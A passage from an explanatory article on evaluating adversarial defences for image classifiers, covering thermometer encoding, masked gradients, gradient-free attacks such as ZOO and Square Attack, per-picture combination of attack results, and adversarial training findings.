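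One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten positions, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding stays the same until the pixel crosses a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model cut that to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a warning sign, replaced the thresholds with a smooth function during backpropagation, and reduced the accuracy to 30%. They describe the defence as significantly weaker than adversarial training alone.

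### What a gradient-free attack adds to an evaluation

The thermometer case shows why an evaluator should run an attack like ZOO alongside a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. If the query-based attack finds closer adversarial examples, the white-box attack was weaker than it should have been, and its result overstates the model's robustness.

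Suppose an evaluator tests two pictures and records the L2 distortion of the closest adversarial example that each attack finds:

| Picture | White-box attack | Query-based attack | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Since each success gives an upper bound, the evaluator should keep the smaller number in each row. These numbers average 1.25, which is lower than the average for either attack alone. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks picture by picture like this instead of reporting only the attack with the best average.

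The second picture is worth checking because the white-box attack missed an adversarial example at a third of the distance. Small differences can come from random choices in the search, but large differences on many pictures suggest masked gradients.

A failed ZOO attack doesn't establish a bound on the model's robustness, because ZOO can fail for unrelated reasons, such as noisy scores or too few iterations. It also fails against some defenses that defeat backpropagation. With thermometer encoding, as with decision trees, ZOO's two queries would almost never fall on different sides of a threshold, so it would measure a slope of zero. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

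Some of their checks can reveal when an attack has failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. With no limit on distortion, an attack should succeed on every picture, because the attacker could replace the picture entirely. Raising the limit should also raise the success rate. If either check fails, the evaluator should fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the model. With ZOO, that means trying several values of h and confirming that the loss changes between queries. Evaluators who have the model should also bypass anything that alters its scores.

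### Adversarial training and current tests

In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training against attacks that use measured slopes. Two of these were standard adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made against the network itself, and ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples made against other networks. Both gave some protection against single-step attacks, but iterative attacks with measured slopes still succeeded more than 70% of the time, whether targeted or untargeted.

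The third kind, iterative adversarial training, uses examples from a many-step attack. Bhagoji and colleagues found it quite robust against every black-box attack they tried. Athalye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with white-box tests. The iteratively trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, and it showed no signs of masked gradients. Limited success by attacks both with and without gradients is much stronger evidence of robustness than limited success by only one kind, though it is still not proof. The network also mislabelled more than half the pictures under attack, including some it would have got wrong anyway.

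Evaluators have since replaced ZOO with other attacks for this purpose. *Dashed Line Defense* used only Square Attack, because a 2025 benchmark of black-box attacks had ranked it the strongest score-based method. AutoAttack, a widely used set of tests from the 2020 paper on parameter-free attacks, runs Square Attack alongside three white-box attacks. Square Attack doesn't divide by a small step, so it avoids ZOO's sensitivity to rounding and tiny amounts of noise.

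A standard set of attacks is only a starting point for testing a new defence. Athalye and colleagues call for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. For the three 2026 defences, that would mean trying the ratio of two gaps against random scaling, the inverse formula against the dashed lines, and the log-probability margin against Gradient Confusion.
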